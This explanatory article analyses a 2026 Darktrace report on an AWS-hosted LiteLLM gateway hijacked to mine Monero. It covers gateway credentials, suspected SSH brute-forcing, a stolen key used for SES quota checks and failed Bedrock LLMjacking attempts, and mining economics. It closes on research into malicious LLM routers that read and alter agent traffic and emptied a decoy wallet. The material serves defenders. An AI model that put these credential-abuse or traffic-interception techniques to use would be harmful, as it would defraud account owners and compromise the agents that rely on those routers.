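# The hijacking of an AI gateway connected to Amazon Bedrock for cryptocurrency mining (2026)

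## What is an AI gateway, and why can it reach Amazon Bedrock?

On 9 July 2026 the British security company Darktrace described a break-in at a customer, in which a server rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS) had apparently been mining cryptocurrency for the intruder. The server looked like an AI gateway, a machine that stands between an organisation's applications and the AI models they use. It had access to Amazon Bedrock, the AWS product through which customers call such models. SiliconANGLE reported the break-in the same day in *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026). Darktrace's account, which appears in full in KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*, documents one server and one use of it, mining, although TechRadar's headline on 13 July referred to gateways, in the plural, hijacked "to steal crypto".

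Intruders have mined on other people's cloud servers for years. This case got attention because of what else the server could reach.

### Why organisations run a gateway

A company with one program that calls one AI model has little use for a gateway. The developer gets a secret key from the model's maker and sets up the program to use it, and the maker sends a bill. With thirty programs and four model makers, copies of the keys end up all over the company, nobody can tell which team ran up the bill, and switching to another maker's model requires changing code because the makers' interfaces differ.

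A gateway, or large language model (LLM) proxy, moves all of that to one place. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway from BerriAI, is widely used. According to its own overview, it gives applications a single address for more than 100 model providers. Applications send every request in the format of OpenAI's API, the interface programs use to call OpenAI's models, so a program that already works with OpenAI can use another company's model without new code.

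The gateway also handles administration. The operator gives each user, team or project a virtual key, which works only with the gateway and can have a list of permitted models, a budget and a rate limit. The gateway records the cost of each request and which key was used. It can also mask personal data before a request reaches a model, and redirect traffic when a provider has an outage. The same keys can give access to external tools and AI agents that the operator has connected. BerriAI recommends its programming library instead for a single Python application that needs none of these features.

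LiteLLM has 97 million downloads a month and 59,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs*. Downloads include automated reinstallations, so the download figure is a poor measure of how many gateways are running. LiteLLM is also built into other AI platforms, and some organisations run it without having chosen to.

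### One request, from the application to the bill

Amazon Bedrock is itself a single point of access to AI models from different companies. AWS runs the models on its own machines, so customers don't have to manage servers for them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock FAQs* lists suppliers including Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and AWS has since added Grok 4.6 from xAI. An organisation that already has an AWS account can therefore use models from rival companies through that account.

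Suppose a company has a program that summarises customers' emails using a model on Bedrock, which it reaches through LiteLLM. The program sends its virtual key to the gateway with each email and needs no AWS credentials of its own. The sample code in LiteLLM's *Bedrock (boto3) SDK* uses boto3, AWS's standard Python library. It fills the fields for AWS credentials with dummy values, which the library requires but the gateway ignores.

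According to LiteLLM's *Life of a Request*, the gateway next looks up the virtual key, first in a fast temporary store and then, if it isn't there, in its database, and checks that the key is valid and within its budget. In a deployment that Intel documents, a request with an invalid key gets an error message and goes no further. The gateway then checks the rate limits, which cap requests and tokens per minute (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). Separate limits can apply to the key, its user, the team and the whole server.

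A component called the router then picks where to send the request. If the operator has set up the same model in two AWS regions under one name, the router spreads requests between them. If one deployment fails, the router retries the request on another with the same name. If they all fail, it can fall back to a different model.

LiteLLM then translates the request into the form that Bedrock expects. AWS does not recognize the virtual key, so the gateway must sign the request with an AWS credential. It computes a signature from the secret part of the credential and the contents of the request, and AWS repeats the computation to check it. The gateway never sends the secret, and the signature changes with each request, whereas an ordinary API key is sent unchanged every time. LiteLLM's *MCP* describes the same signing for calls to external tools.

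AWS checks the signature and whether the identity behind it may call this model. If both checks pass, Bedrock runs the model and returns the answer to the program through the gateway. The charge for text models depends on the number of input and output tokens, according to Red Hat's *Amazon Bedrock*. AWS bills the account that owns the credentials, regardless of who wrote the prompt or why.

LiteLLM records the cost of a request only after returning the answer. Its records name the virtual key and the team, while AWS's records identify only the gateway as the sender. An option described in LiteLLM's *AWS Bedrock* passes the name of the key or team to Bedrock, but it is off by default, and AWS records the name only if the customer has also turned on logging of model calls.

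### Where the AWS credentials come from

The server in Darktrace's case was an EC2 instance, a virtual server rented through AWS's Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2) service. The customer runs it much like its own computer. Running on an instance doesn't by itself give a program permission to use other AWS services. The program has to present credentials like any other caller, and a system called Identity and Access Management (IAM) determines what the identity behind them may do.

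One type of credential is the long-term access key, which consists of an identifier and a secret. It belongs to an IAM user, an identity the customer has set up for a person or a program. AWS shows the secret only when the customer creates the key. Unless the customer has added restrictions, the key works from any computer that has a copy, until someone revokes it. AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users* calls IAM users with access keys "an account security risk" and tells customers to prefer temporary credentials.

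Temporary credentials come from an IAM role, an identity with permissions but no permanent key. AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* describes how an administrator creates the role, lists the actions it allows, and attaches it to the instance through an instance profile, a container that holds exactly one role. Programs on the instance can then fetch the role's credentials from the instance metadata service, an internal address that the instance can query about itself, so nobody has to type a secret into a file. AWS replaces these credentials automatically, and according to its *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, a new set is available at least five minutes before the old one expires.

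A gateway's operator can enter an access key in the settings, and LiteLLM will sign requests with it. If the operator leaves those fields empty, LiteLLM relies on boto3, which searches a series of standard places for credentials and can find those of the instance's role. LiteLLM also accepts a Bedrock API key, a plain secret that requires no signing. OpenHands, a tool for AI coding agents, also explains to its users how to rely on a role. They attach one with Bedrock permissions and leave out the access keys, and the AWS software handles authentication.

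Not every product has offered this choice. The software company GitLab has its own AI gateway, and GitLab's *Support AWS Instance Profile Credentials when Authenticating AI Gateway with AWS Bedrock* is a request to change how it worked. Operators had to supply an access key when they started the gateway, but some customers wanted to use an instance profile to avoid storing long-term credentials.

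The server at Darktrace's customer had an instance profile with access to Bedrock, so programs on the server could get temporary credentials. Darktrace does not report whether LiteLLM relied on these credentials or also had an access key in its settings.

A thief who copies an access key can use it from elsewhere for months, whereas copied temporary credentials soon expire. But an intruder who stays on the server can fetch the next set, as the gateway does, so the instance profile gives much better protection after the owner has removed the intruder than before. The instance profile also covers only AWS. A gateway that sends some requests straight to OpenAI or Google needs a provider key for each, meaning the secret used to call and pay for that company's service, and the operator has to store those keys where the gateway can read them. A gateway on EC2 may well have temporary credentials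 for Bedrock and a few permanent keys for other providers.

### What a gateway may hold

Sean Malone, chief information security officer at BeyondTrust, told SiliconANGLE that "blast radius" is the one reason a gateway compromise matters, because a routine intrusion reaches a machine that brings together credentials, cloud permissions and model access. BeyondTrust sells identity security, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. The product documentation mostly supports the claim, though the extent depends on the installation.

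According to Microsoft, whose researchers investigated a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway, such a server may hold or be able to retrieve, among other things, provider keys, the master key, records of virtual keys, routing settings and the database connection string. The connection string contains the database's address and usually its user name and password.

LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* shows that an administrator can use the master key to create virtual keys, block them and look up what each has spent. By default, a virtual key inherits its owner's management rights, so one that belongs to an administrator can also create and change other keys. An ordinary virtual key works only at that gateway and within its limits. A provider key can be used directly with the model company, bypassing the gateway's budgets. The role's temporary credentials can also bypass those budgets, because Bedrock accepts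 them whether or not the request comes through LiteLLM.

The database holds the virtual keys, users, teams and budgets, plus a log of requests with their cost and timing. It also holds the model configurations if the operator has chosen to keep them there, according to LiteLLM's *What is stored in the DB*. LiteLLM does not store the text of prompts and answers by default, according to its *Getting Started with UI Logs*. An administrator can turn storage on from a web page immediately, without a restart, so the default does little to stop somebody who has the master key. The text passes through the server's memory whether or not it is stored.

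An intruder who controls the server can gain control of all this because the gateway needs its secrets in usable form. LiteLLM encrypts the credentials in its database with a secret called the salt key, but the running gateway needs that key to read them. The sample installation in LiteLLM's *Production rollout* puts the salt key, the master key and an OpenAI key together in one settings file. The same guide tells operators to keep the master key and provider keys in a secret manager, a separate service that supplies secrets to authorised programs. This removes them from the file, but the gateway must still be able to retrieve them, and an intruder who can act as the gateway may be able to do the same.

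Logging in to the server does not automatically give an intruder access to everything on it. If the intruder gets in as an ordinary user and the gateway runs under a different account, the operating system may block access to the gateway's files and memory. This restriction does not stop an intruder who has administrator rights or controls the gateway process itself. Credentials from the instance profile are easier to get, since any program on the instance can normally request them unless the operator has blocked those requests.

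What an intruder can take from a gateway also varies widely. A small gateway might consist of a settings file and an instance profile whose role permits nothing except calling two Bedrock models. It would hold no provider keys, and without a database it would have no virtual keys or spending log. It would also have no working budget; LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* warns that without a database LiteLLM skips the overall spending check and keeps serving requests past the limit. A gateway for a whole company might hold keys for half a dozen providers and thousands of virtual keys, store prompts, and have a role that somebody gave broad permissions to save time. The title of Vijayan's *AI gateways offer attackers the keys to the kingdom* fits the company gateway but would be an exaggeration for the small one.

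Darktrace does not say where on this range its customer's server falls. It reports that the instance was named "LiteLLM-Proxy" and that the instance profile had access to Bedrock resources. It does not list the role's permissions or mention any provider keys, database or stored prompts.

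## What did Darktrace find in June 2026?

Darktrace had no logs from the server itself, which explains much of the hedging in its report. It had records of the connections into and out of the machine, and of requests that identities in the customer's account sent to AWS. It could therefore tell when the server exchanged data with another computer, and how much, but not who had logged in or which programs were running.

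### The mining on 12 June

The server apparently accepted SSH connections from anywhere on the internet, so anyone could try to log in. SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote server and run commands on it. It normally uses port 22, one of a computer's numbered channels for network connections, and AWS customers choose which outside addresses can reach each port. KBI.Media's copy of the report gives the setting for port 22 as 0.0.0.0/0, which made the port reachable from the public internet, according to Security Buzz's *Cryptomining on AI Gateway Shows Cloud Risks Moving Into AI Stack*.

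Before the mining began, Darktrace recorded a large number of outside connections to port 22, most from a single address. Many lasted only a few seconds, as a scan or failed login would. Darktrace took them as a sign of brute-forcing, in which a program tries one password after another until one works.

This is weak evidence that anybody got in. Automated programs look for open SSH ports all over the internet, so a server like this one would attract login attempts whether or not any succeeded. Darktrace could not tell whether one did. It also does not report whether any connection lasted long enough for somebody to do something on the server, or whether the server accepted passwords. If it accepted only cryptographic keys, brute-forcing would not have worked, because nobody can guess such a key in practice. Darktrace says only that SSH is a plausible way in.

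KBI.Media's introduction to the report states as fact that the attacker got in by brute force, which Darktrace did not establish. Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026) notes that Darktrace could not confirm a login, but still summarizes the case as "exposed service to brute force to resource abuse". Darktrace's own wording contributed to the confusion. Its overview puts "brute-forced access" first in the sequence that the activity appears to follow, and explains only a few paragraphs later that Darktrace saw no successful login.

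At some point after these attempts, the server downloaded 3.42 MB of data from an outside machine over HTTP, the unencrypted form of web traffic. That machine appeared to host a ZIP archive containing XMRig, a common open-source program for mining the cryptocurrency Monero. Darktrace bases this on urlscan and VirusTotal, two public services that collect information on web addresses and suspicious files. It does not say that it examined the data the server received, although Expert Insights writes that the server downloaded XMRig.

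A few minutes later the server connected to a mining pool, a service that hands out mining work to many machines and shares the reward. It then connected repeatedly, as a miner does to collect work and submit results. The traffic was encrypted and used port 443, the port that secure websites normally use, so a single connection would hardly have stood out. Darktrace says it recognised the traffic as suspicious from the destination, the number of connections and the lack of similar activity.

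The evidence of mining is much stronger than the evidence that the attacker got in through SSH. An AI gateway has no ordinary reason to contact a mining pool, let alone repeatedly after downloading data from a machine that seems to distribute mining software. Darktrace reports that the first connection to the pool came a few minutes after the download. It doesn't say how far apart the login attempts and the download were, only that the attempts came before the mining. The gap matters because attempts made an hour before the download would be stronger evidence than attempts made a week before.

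Darktrace found no evidence that the intruder used any of the publicly disclosed flaws in LiteLLM, which had drawn attackers' attention in the preceding months. Without logs from the server, such evidence would have been hard to find, so a LiteLLM flaw remains possible, though nothing in the case points to one. Darktrace also reports no breach of Bedrock. The gateway was the customer's own server, although the Expert Insights headline could be read to mean that an AWS product had failed. Darktrace mentions no calls to Bedrock models from that server on the day of the mining.

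### The alert and the shutdown

The connections to the pool set off an alert called "Compromise / High Priority Crypto Currency Mining". This alert has nothing to do with AI, and it also appears in an earlier mining case that Darktrace presents on its website as a success for its round-the-clock monitoring. In the June case, another Darktrace product, Cyber AI Analyst, grouped the related events into a single summary. Analysts at the company's security operations centre, which reviews alerts, then checked the activity and notified the customer.

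Someone, presumably the customer acting on the warning, then shut the server down. Darktrace does not say who did it or how long after the alert.

Darktrace sells the detection and the review service that it describes in its report, and in the conclusion it credits its own "behavioral analysis" with revealing the risk. On 3 August, less than four weeks after publishing the report, Darktrace (2026) announced a new platform that includes a product for securing AI systems and agents. This incident promotes that product better than a mining case on an ordinary web server would have. Nathaniel Jones, a Darktrace vice president, called the incident "the tip of the iceberg" in a comment that Vijayan quotes, but a case involving one customer's server is not enough evidence for that claim.

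Darktrace's commercial interest is a stronger reason to doubt its claims about the case's importance than its account of the events. Darktrace repeatedly says what it could not confirm, and an invented success story would probably have fewer gaps. But nobody outside Darktrace has published a check of its records. SiliconANGLE, Expert Insights and Security Buzz all rely on its account, and none quotes the customer or AWS.

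### A different identity on 13 June

The next day Darktrace noticed suspicious requests from an IAM user, an identity separate from the gateway's role. The sender had a long-term access key. The requests went to the AWS control plane, the interfaces customers use to manage accounts, permissions and services, so the sender did not need to log in to any of the customer's servers.

One request, GetSendQuota, retrieves the limits on how much email the account may send through Amazon Simple Email Service (SES), AWS's bulk email product. The user had not made this request for at least three months. It came from an internet address in Vietnam, while the user's earlier activity had mostly come from Amazon's own addresses. It was also sent through the AWS command-line interface, a tool for sending AWS requests from a terminal, which was unusual for this user.

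Activity from Amazon addresses suggests that a program running on AWS normally used the key. Someone else using a copy of the key would produce the kind of change Darktrace saw. The Vietnamese address is weak evidence of where that person was, because they could have routed the traffic through a machine in Vietnam from anywhere.

The sending quota shows a spammer whether the account can send mail in volume. AWS keeps new SES accounts in a "sandbox", where they can send at most 200 messages in 24 hours and only to addresses that the owner has verified. An account outside the sandbox can send far more, often from a domain that recipients trust. The security company Permiso has an alert for quota checks made with a long-term key, because attackers often make them before a mailing campaign. In the intrusion described in Wiz's *From Compromised Keys to Phishing Campaigns*, somebody with a stolen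 key checked the quota and soon afterwards sent a burst of requests to update the account's email details, all within ten seconds. Intruders may also check the quota so that they can sell the access. Datadog suspected that the intruder in its *Tales from the cloud trenches* either planned to return later or wanted to resell the access to spammers.

The same user also tried to list the AI models available on Bedrock (ListFoundationModels) and to call one (InvokeModel), but both requests failed. The two requests look like an attempt at LLMjacking, which means using stolen access to run AI models at the victim's expense. An intruder would list the models to learn which ones the account offers, then make a test call to check whether the key can run one.

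Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* (2026) is a detection rule for almost this behaviour. It raises an alert when someone with a long-term key lists the models and then calls one within 15 minutes. According to Elastic, most legitimate programs that use Bedrock have temporary credentials, so this pattern is unusual in normal operation. The match with Darktrace's case is imperfect because Darktrace does not give the order of the two requests or the time between them. Darktrace also gives no reason for the failures, but the simplest explanation is that the IAM user had no permission to use Bedrock.

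The intruder also tried to create a new IAM user, with a name that Darktrace calls "low-meaning", presumably a random-looking string. Darktrace reads this as a possible attempt to gain persistence, meaning lasting access, because a new user can have its own access key, which the intruder can keep using if the owner discovers the theft and revokes the stolen one. A new user can also be used for LLMjacking. Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking* recounts a case from the security company Fortinet's FortiGuard Labs in which someone with an administrator's key created a new identity, subscribed it to AI models and began to call them.

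Darktrace says that the Bedrock requests failed, but it doesn't say whether the attempt to create a new user succeeded. If it did, revoking the original key would not have been enough to shut the intruder out. Darktrace describes the day's activity as "potential credential compromise or misuse", so the theft of the key is also an inference, though a reasonable one.

### Did the same intruder act on both days?

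The two sets of events happened on consecutive days at the same customer, and both involved an identity with some connection to Bedrock, or at least one used by someone interested in it. The first could have led to the second if an intruder on the server found a long-term access key in the gateway's settings on 12 June and tried it from another computer the next day. The IAM user's history fits this, since requests made with a key on the gateway would normally come from an Amazon address.

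The failed Bedrock calls fit this explanation less well. If the gateway used this key to reach Bedrock, the calls should have worked, unless the customer had already restricted the key after the alert. The key might have been on the server for some other purpose. But an intruder who controlled the gateway and wanted AI models would have done better to use the temporary credentials of the gateway's own role, which had access to Bedrock.

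Another, more ordinary explanation is that the key leaked somewhere else and a different intruder found it. Permiso's *Exploiting Hosted Models* reports that attackers with exposed long-term keys had for years almost always tried SES for spam, EC2 for mining and IAM for more permissions or lasting access. Permiso had then seen them add Bedrock. The requests of 13 June went to three of these four services, so they look like the standard routine for a stolen key, which does not require a break-in at a gateway.

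Much of this routine is automatic. For Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild*, researchers posted working AWS keys on public platforms and watched bots find them, test their permissions and try to call AI models. Permiso ran a similar test in 2024 with a key on GitHub, and the first attempts to use it came "within minutes", according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*. An organisation that left a login port open to the whole internet may well have been careless with a key too, and two unrelated intruders could have arrived in the same week.

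Darktrace considered a connection between the activity on the two days possible but found too little evidence to establish one, which seems right. The timing is suggestive, but the reported details include no specific link, such as an address that appears on both days or a sign that the key had been on the gateway.

### What the missing records leave open

The table separates what Darktrace recorded from the conclusions that it or others drew.

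| Observed | Inferred | Not known |
|---|---|---|
| An EC2 instance named "LiteLLM-Proxy", with access to Bedrock through its instance profile | The server was a working LiteLLM gateway | Who the customer was |
| An SSH port apparently open to the internet, and many short connections, mostly from one address | Somebody was trying to guess a login, and SSH was a plausible way in | Whether any SSH login succeeded |
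| A download of 3.42 MB from an outside machine | The download contained XMRig | How the miner got started |
| Repeated encrypted connections to a mining pool, beginning minutes after the download | The server was mining for an intruder | Who the intruder was, how long the mining lasted and what it cost |
| An alert, a warning to the customer and a shutdown | The customer shut the server down because of the warning | How soon after the alert the shutdown came |
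| On 13 June, a long-term key in use from an address located in Vietnam: an email quota request, failed Bedrock requests and an attempt to create a user | Somebody had stolen or misused the key | How they got the key, whether the new user came into existence, and whether the two days are linked |

Darktrace did not have the server logs that would have shown how the attack began. A Linux server normally records accepted and refused SSH logins, which would show whether one of the guesses worked. To learn how the miner started, investigators would also need a record of the programs that ran on the server and which account launched each one. If LiteLLM had launched the miner, for instance, they would suspect the gateway software rather than SSH. Darktrace does not say whether the customer had these records and did not share them, or whether they never existed.

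It is harder to determine whether the events of the two days are linked, because AWS records the use of a key but not the copying of it. The customer could have checked whether the gateway held a copy of the key, and a log of access to the server's files might have shown somebody reading it. The customer could also have looked for earlier use of the key from unfamiliar addresses. If a stranger had used it before the break-in at the gateway, that would be strong evidence against a link.

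Darktrace had only internet addresses to identify the intruder, and these belong to machines that somebody may have rented or broken into. Mining software normally sends the pool an account name or a wallet address so that the pool can pay the reward, but Darktrace couldn't read this because the traffic was encrypted. The assumption that an outsider installed the miner is also based on circumstantial evidence, since network records look much the same when an employee with a valid login installs one. Darktrace knows who the customer is but has not published the name.

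Darktrace presumably also knows roughly how long the mining lasted, since it recorded the connections to the pool, but it has not published the times of the last connection or the shutdown. The cost would depend on the size of the server and the customer's bill, which are not public either. It may have been small, because AWS charges for most EC2 instances by running time, however hard the processor works. A miner on a server that was running anyway can slow down the owner's programs without adding much to the bill.

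## Was cryptocurrency stolen, as the headline said?

No, Darktrace did not report the theft of any coins or mention any wallet or exchange account that an intruder could have emptied. The intruder took computing power and apparently used it to earn new coins. This is called cryptomining, or cryptojacking when it is done on someone else's machine without permission. A victim of cryptojacking loses processor time rather than coins, and may never have owned any cryptocurrency.

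### The headline and the finding

Fadilpašić (2026) covered the case for TechRadar on 13 July. The first half of the headline, *Cryptomining can be a lucrative post-compromise activity in cloud environments*, quotes a sentence from Darktrace's report. The second half reads "Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked to steal crypto". TechRadar's own summary line contradicts the claim of theft, describing the gateways as "used to enable cryptocurrency mining". TechRadar also supplies a shorter headline for link previews on some social networks, which omits the quotation about mining but keeps the claim of theft.

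The intruder mined coins and did not steal them, contrary to the headline. The headline also refers to several gateways, and its phrase "are being hijacked" suggests an established pattern, but Darktrace's report covers a single case involving one gateway.

SiliconANGLE had avoided all three mistakes four days earlier, with a headline about one gateway "hijacked for cryptomining". The mistaken plural may come partly from Darktrace, which wrote about AI gateways in general as targets and whose vice president called the case the tip of an iceberg. Intruders also attacked other gateways in 2026, but those were separate cases.

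The word "steal" is harder to explain, because most readers would take "steal crypto" to mean that somebody lost coins. The intruder did take computing time without paying for it, so one could loosely call the mined coins the proceeds of theft.

### How a suspected login became a fact

Like KBI.Media's introduction, some later summaries presented the suspected SSH login as a fact. ThreatCluster's *Cryptomining Attack Exploits AI Gateway Vulnerabilities in AWS* (2026), an AI-written summary, credits Darktrace's researchers with finding that the attackers got in by brute force, but its list of key points describes this only as "likely". It also dates the mining to 9 July, the day Darktrace published its report. The cloud security company Aviatrix also dates the break-in to July, a month too late.

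Rankiteo's *LiteLLM* strays furthest from Darktrace's report. Rankiteo, which rates companies' cybersecurity, lists the case under LiteLLM as a "vulnerability" with a severity of 85. Its explanation refers to leaks of customer data, but Darktrace reported none. Rankiteo also treats the SSH break-in as certain and blames overly broad permissions, which Darktrace never listed. Some of this may come from the article on another site that Rankiteo cites as its source. Anyone who used the entry to judge LiteLLM would be blaming the software for an intrusion that nobody has shown to involve a flaw in it.

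Darktrace didn't confirm the SSH break-in. Several sites report it, but they all rely on Darktrace's investigation, directly or through each other, so their agreement doesn't confirm it.

### What a miner computes

A cryptocurrency is a record of payments that many computers keep, with no bank to decide which payments count. Monero's network adds payments to the record in batches called blocks, about one every two minutes. Miners compete to add the next block, and the winner receives newly created coins.

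To compete, a miner puts the block's data through a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a random-looking number of fixed length. The network accepts the block only if this number is below a certain target. Nobody can tell in advance which input will produce a low enough number, so the miner keeps changing a small field in the block and trying again. Other computers need only one calculation to check a winning result. The method is called "proof of work" because a very low number is good evidence that somebody made a great many attempts.

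Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) explains that in Bitcoin, the result has to start with a certain number of zero bits, and each extra zero doubles the difficulty. Monero's network keeps adjusting its difficulty so that blocks arrive at a steady rate however many miners take part. CoinWarz's *Monero Hashrate Chart* put the difficulty at about 782 billion on 18 May 2026, which means miners needed about that many attempts, on average, to find a block. Dividing by the 120 seconds between blocks gives the network's hash rate, 6.52 billion attempts per second, which is an estimate of the combined speed of all Monero miners.

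### Why ordinary servers can mine Monero

An intruder who mined Bitcoin on a rented server would earn almost nothing. Bitcoin's hash function performs the same few operations on every input and needs little memory, so manufacturers can build chips that compute only that function. These chips, called application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), are so efficient that ordinary processors can't compete. They have also concentrated much of Bitcoin's mining among a few large operators, which Monero's developers wanted to avoid.

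Monero therefore uses an algorithm called RandomX. To compute a single hash, the miner has to run a series of randomly generated programs, which general-purpose processors are designed to do. Trail of Bits, a security company that reviewed RandomX for the blockchain project Arweave, describes the process in detail.

The miner first fills a large area of memory with data that it can reuse for many attempts. In the faster of RandomX's two modes, this takes a little over 2 GB. Most computers have that much memory, but adding it to a specialised chip is expensive. For each attempt, the miner uses the block's data to fill a smaller working area that fits in the cache, the very fast memory built into the processor.

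Next, the miner generates a random program and runs it. The program does arithmetic with whole numbers and decimals, reads and writes the working area, and sometimes jumps to a different instruction depending on a result. Ordinary processors have circuits for all of this. An ASIC would need them too, which would take up space and remove much of its advantage. The miner runs eight programs in a row, each determined by the outcome of the one before. A last round of hashing then produces the number that the miner compares with the target.

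The chain of eight programs prevents a shortcut. If each attempt used only one program, somebody could build a cheaper chip that handled just the easy instructions and skipped every program containing a hard one. With eight, there is no way to tell whether the later programs will be easy until the earlier ones have run, so the chip would waste most of its work.

RandomX has not entirely kept out specialised machines. CoinPro's *Monero Under Pressure* reports that the Chinese manufacturer Bitmain introduced one, the Antminer X5, in September 2023 and announced a successor, the X9, in January 2026. Monero's developers released RandomX 2.0 on 25 March to reduce the advantage of such machines. An ordinary server may therefore be a fairly inefficient way to mine Monero, but this matters little to an intruder, who pays for neither the server nor the electricity.

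RandomX also suits the servers that run AI gateways. AI models usually need graphics processors, but a gateway doesn't run the models itself, so the hijacked server probably had only an ordinary processor, which is all RandomX requires.

Monero also appeals to criminals because it is a privacy coin, designed to hide who paid whom and how much. Investigators can't easily trace the proceeds through the public record, as they often can with Bitcoin.

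### XMRig and the mining pool

XMRig is the program that does these calculations. Whoever starts it supplies the address of a mining pool and an account or wallet to credit, and XMRig keeps the processor busy until someone stops it. Darktrace calls it malware, which is fair when it runs on a server without the owner's consent, but many people run the same software on their own computers.

A small server could mine alone, but at 1,000 attempts per second it would need nearly 25 years on average to find one block at May's difficulty. Joining a pool gives it small, regular earnings instead. The pool gives each miner different inputs to try and a much easier target than the network's. Whenever a miner finds a number below the easier target, it sends the result, called a share, to the pool as evidence of its work. Occasionally, a share also meets the network's target. The pool then collects the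 new coins, keeps a fee, and divides the rest among its miners according to the shares they have sent.

MiningBoard's *Monero (XMR) mining* lists 71 Monero pools, some with fees of 0.5% or 1%. The largest, SupportXMR, has 30.7% of the network's computing power.

Pools also make it easy to combine the work of many hijacked servers, since an intruder can have them all credit the same wallet. Some intruders put a proxy, or relay, between the servers and the pool. Defenders can ask the pool to ban the wallet or try to get the intruder's machines taken offline, but both are slow, according to *Disrupting the operations of cryptocurrency mining botnets* (Paganini, 2025). Researchers at the internet company Akamai devised two faster ways to disrupt the mining by targeting the proxies or wallets.

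The traffic between a miner and its pool is light because the computation takes place on the server. The pool sends a short description of the next job, and the miner occasionally sends back a share. If the pool accepts encrypted connections on port 443, as this one did, a firewall that lets a server reach websites will usually let it reach the pool too. An AI gateway is a particularly good place to hide such a connection because it opens encrypted connections to model providers all day. Encryption hides the messages but can leave the name of the pool's server visible, as it did to Darktrace.

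### What one server could earn

The sentence from Darktrace that TechRadar put in its headline calls cryptomining potentially "lucrative". Whether it is depends on a short calculation:

Daily income = (server's hash rate ÷ network's hash rate) × coins issued per day × price of a coin

MiningBoard's *Monero Hashrate* lists a reward of 0.6 coins per block and a block time of 120 seconds, so miners worldwide share 432 new coins a day from 720 blocks. The network's hash rate was 7.17 billion hashes per second on 26 October, according to EconoTimes' *Monero Hashrate Reaches 7.17 GH/s, 4.9% Below January Peak* (2026). A coin was worth $394.13 on 30 November, according to finanzen.ch's *Monero* (2026).

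The hash rate of the hijacked server is unknown, because Darktrace has not published the type of EC2 instance. Suppose it was a small one with two virtual processors, which managed 1,000 hashes per second and cost $0.10 an hour to rent. These are round numbers assumed for the example, not measurements or AWS's list price. The intruder's daily income would then be:

1,000 ÷ 7,170,000,000 × 432 × $394.13 ≈ $0.024

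The intruder would earn about 2.4 cents a day from the server, before the pool's fee. The customer would pay 100 times as much, $2.40 a day, to rent it. The rate of income is almost the same on the mining calculator WhatToMine, where an Antminer X9 running at a million hashes per second earns an estimated $24.73 a day, or 2.5 cents for every thousand hashes per second.

The network figures and the price change quickly, but all the figures below put the server's income at about 4 cents a day or less. With CoinWarz's figures for 18 May, less than four weeks before the break-in, the server would earn 2.6 cents a day. finanzen.net's *Monero* (2026) gives a price of $484.28 for 23 November, a week before the reading of $394.13, and the higher price would bring the income to 2.9 cents. Kryptex's *XMR mining pool* put the network's hash rate at 4.91 billion on 25 July, which would raise the income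 to 3.5 cents at the late-November price. In mid-January, when the price reached a one-year high of $714.30, the server would have earned about 4 cents.

A larger server would earn more, but it would also cost more to rent. MiningBoard's *RandomX* estimates that AMD's EPYC 9965, one of the most powerful server processors on the market, makes a profit of $2.25 a day after electricity. The estimate covers several coins that use RandomX, not just Monero. An intruder who pays no electricity bill would keep somewhat more than $2.25. But cloud companies charge several dollars an hour for a machine of that size, so the rent would still far exceed the intruder's income.

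The victim's loss is less than the server's rent if the server was running anyway, although some cheaper AWS instance types can cost extra under sustained heavy use. The loss is much larger when an intruder uses stolen AWS credentials to start new servers, because the victim pays the full rent for them. Darktrace reports no new servers in this case.

### Why intruders need many servers

At 2.4 cents a day, an intruder who spent an hour breaking into one server by hand, and valued that hour at $20, would need to run the miner for more than two years to break even. But a program can try thousands of addresses and install the same miner wherever it gets in. Each additional server then costs the intruder almost nothing, so even a tiny income is profitable.

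The number of servers has to be large, as the table shows for servers like the one in the example.

| Servers mining all day | Intruder's income per day | Rental value per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.02 | $2.40 |
| 141 | $3.35 | $338 |
| 10,000 | $237 | $24,000 |

The middle row is based on another investigation, in which Darktrace found an intruder's control panel for 141 hijacked servers, managed with a monitoring tool called Nezha. The intruder did not necessarily want the servers for mining, but if all of them had mined Monero without interruption, they would have brought in about $1,200 a year. Only 45 were still online when Darktrace looked. Most had just one or two processor cores, so 1,000 hashes per second may be too high, and Darktrace thought they were probably of limited value to the intruder.

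Prules on minimum amounts can also be an obstacle for small operations. At least two of the pools on MiningBoard's list have a minimum of 0.25 coins, presumably the smallest amount they will pay out. The server in the example would take more than 11 years to earn that much, while 141 such servers would take about a month. Other pools may have lower minimums, but one small server would still take a long time to earn very little.

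Mining on other people's servers can therefore be lucrative, as Darktrace wrote, but one small gateway would not earn much. The intruder at Darktrace's customer was probably running the same miner on many other machines and took this server because it was easy to get into. Someone who had recognised it as an AI gateway could have used its access to AI models, which was more valuable than mining.

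## Can an AI gateway be used to steal coins?

Whoever controls a server that relays messages to an AI model can steal coins if the key to a wallet passes through it. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 428 such servers, one of which emptied a decoy wallet holding less than $50 in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. The team, which included University of California researchers, published the paper on 9 April, two months before the mining at Darktrace's customer. The two cases have no known connection.

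Liu and colleagues call the servers routers. A router does the same job as an AI gateway, but the ones they tested belonged to strangers who sold access or gave it away. People use such routers to save money, or because they live where they can't easily buy access from the model companies.

### Copying a secret, changing an instruction

A user's connection to a router and the router's connection to the model company are encrypted separately. The router decrypts each message that arrives on one connection and encrypts it again for the other. Between those two steps, anyone who controls the router can read and change the message. Encryption protects messages from eavesdroppers on the network, but not at the router, whose address the user entered voluntarily.

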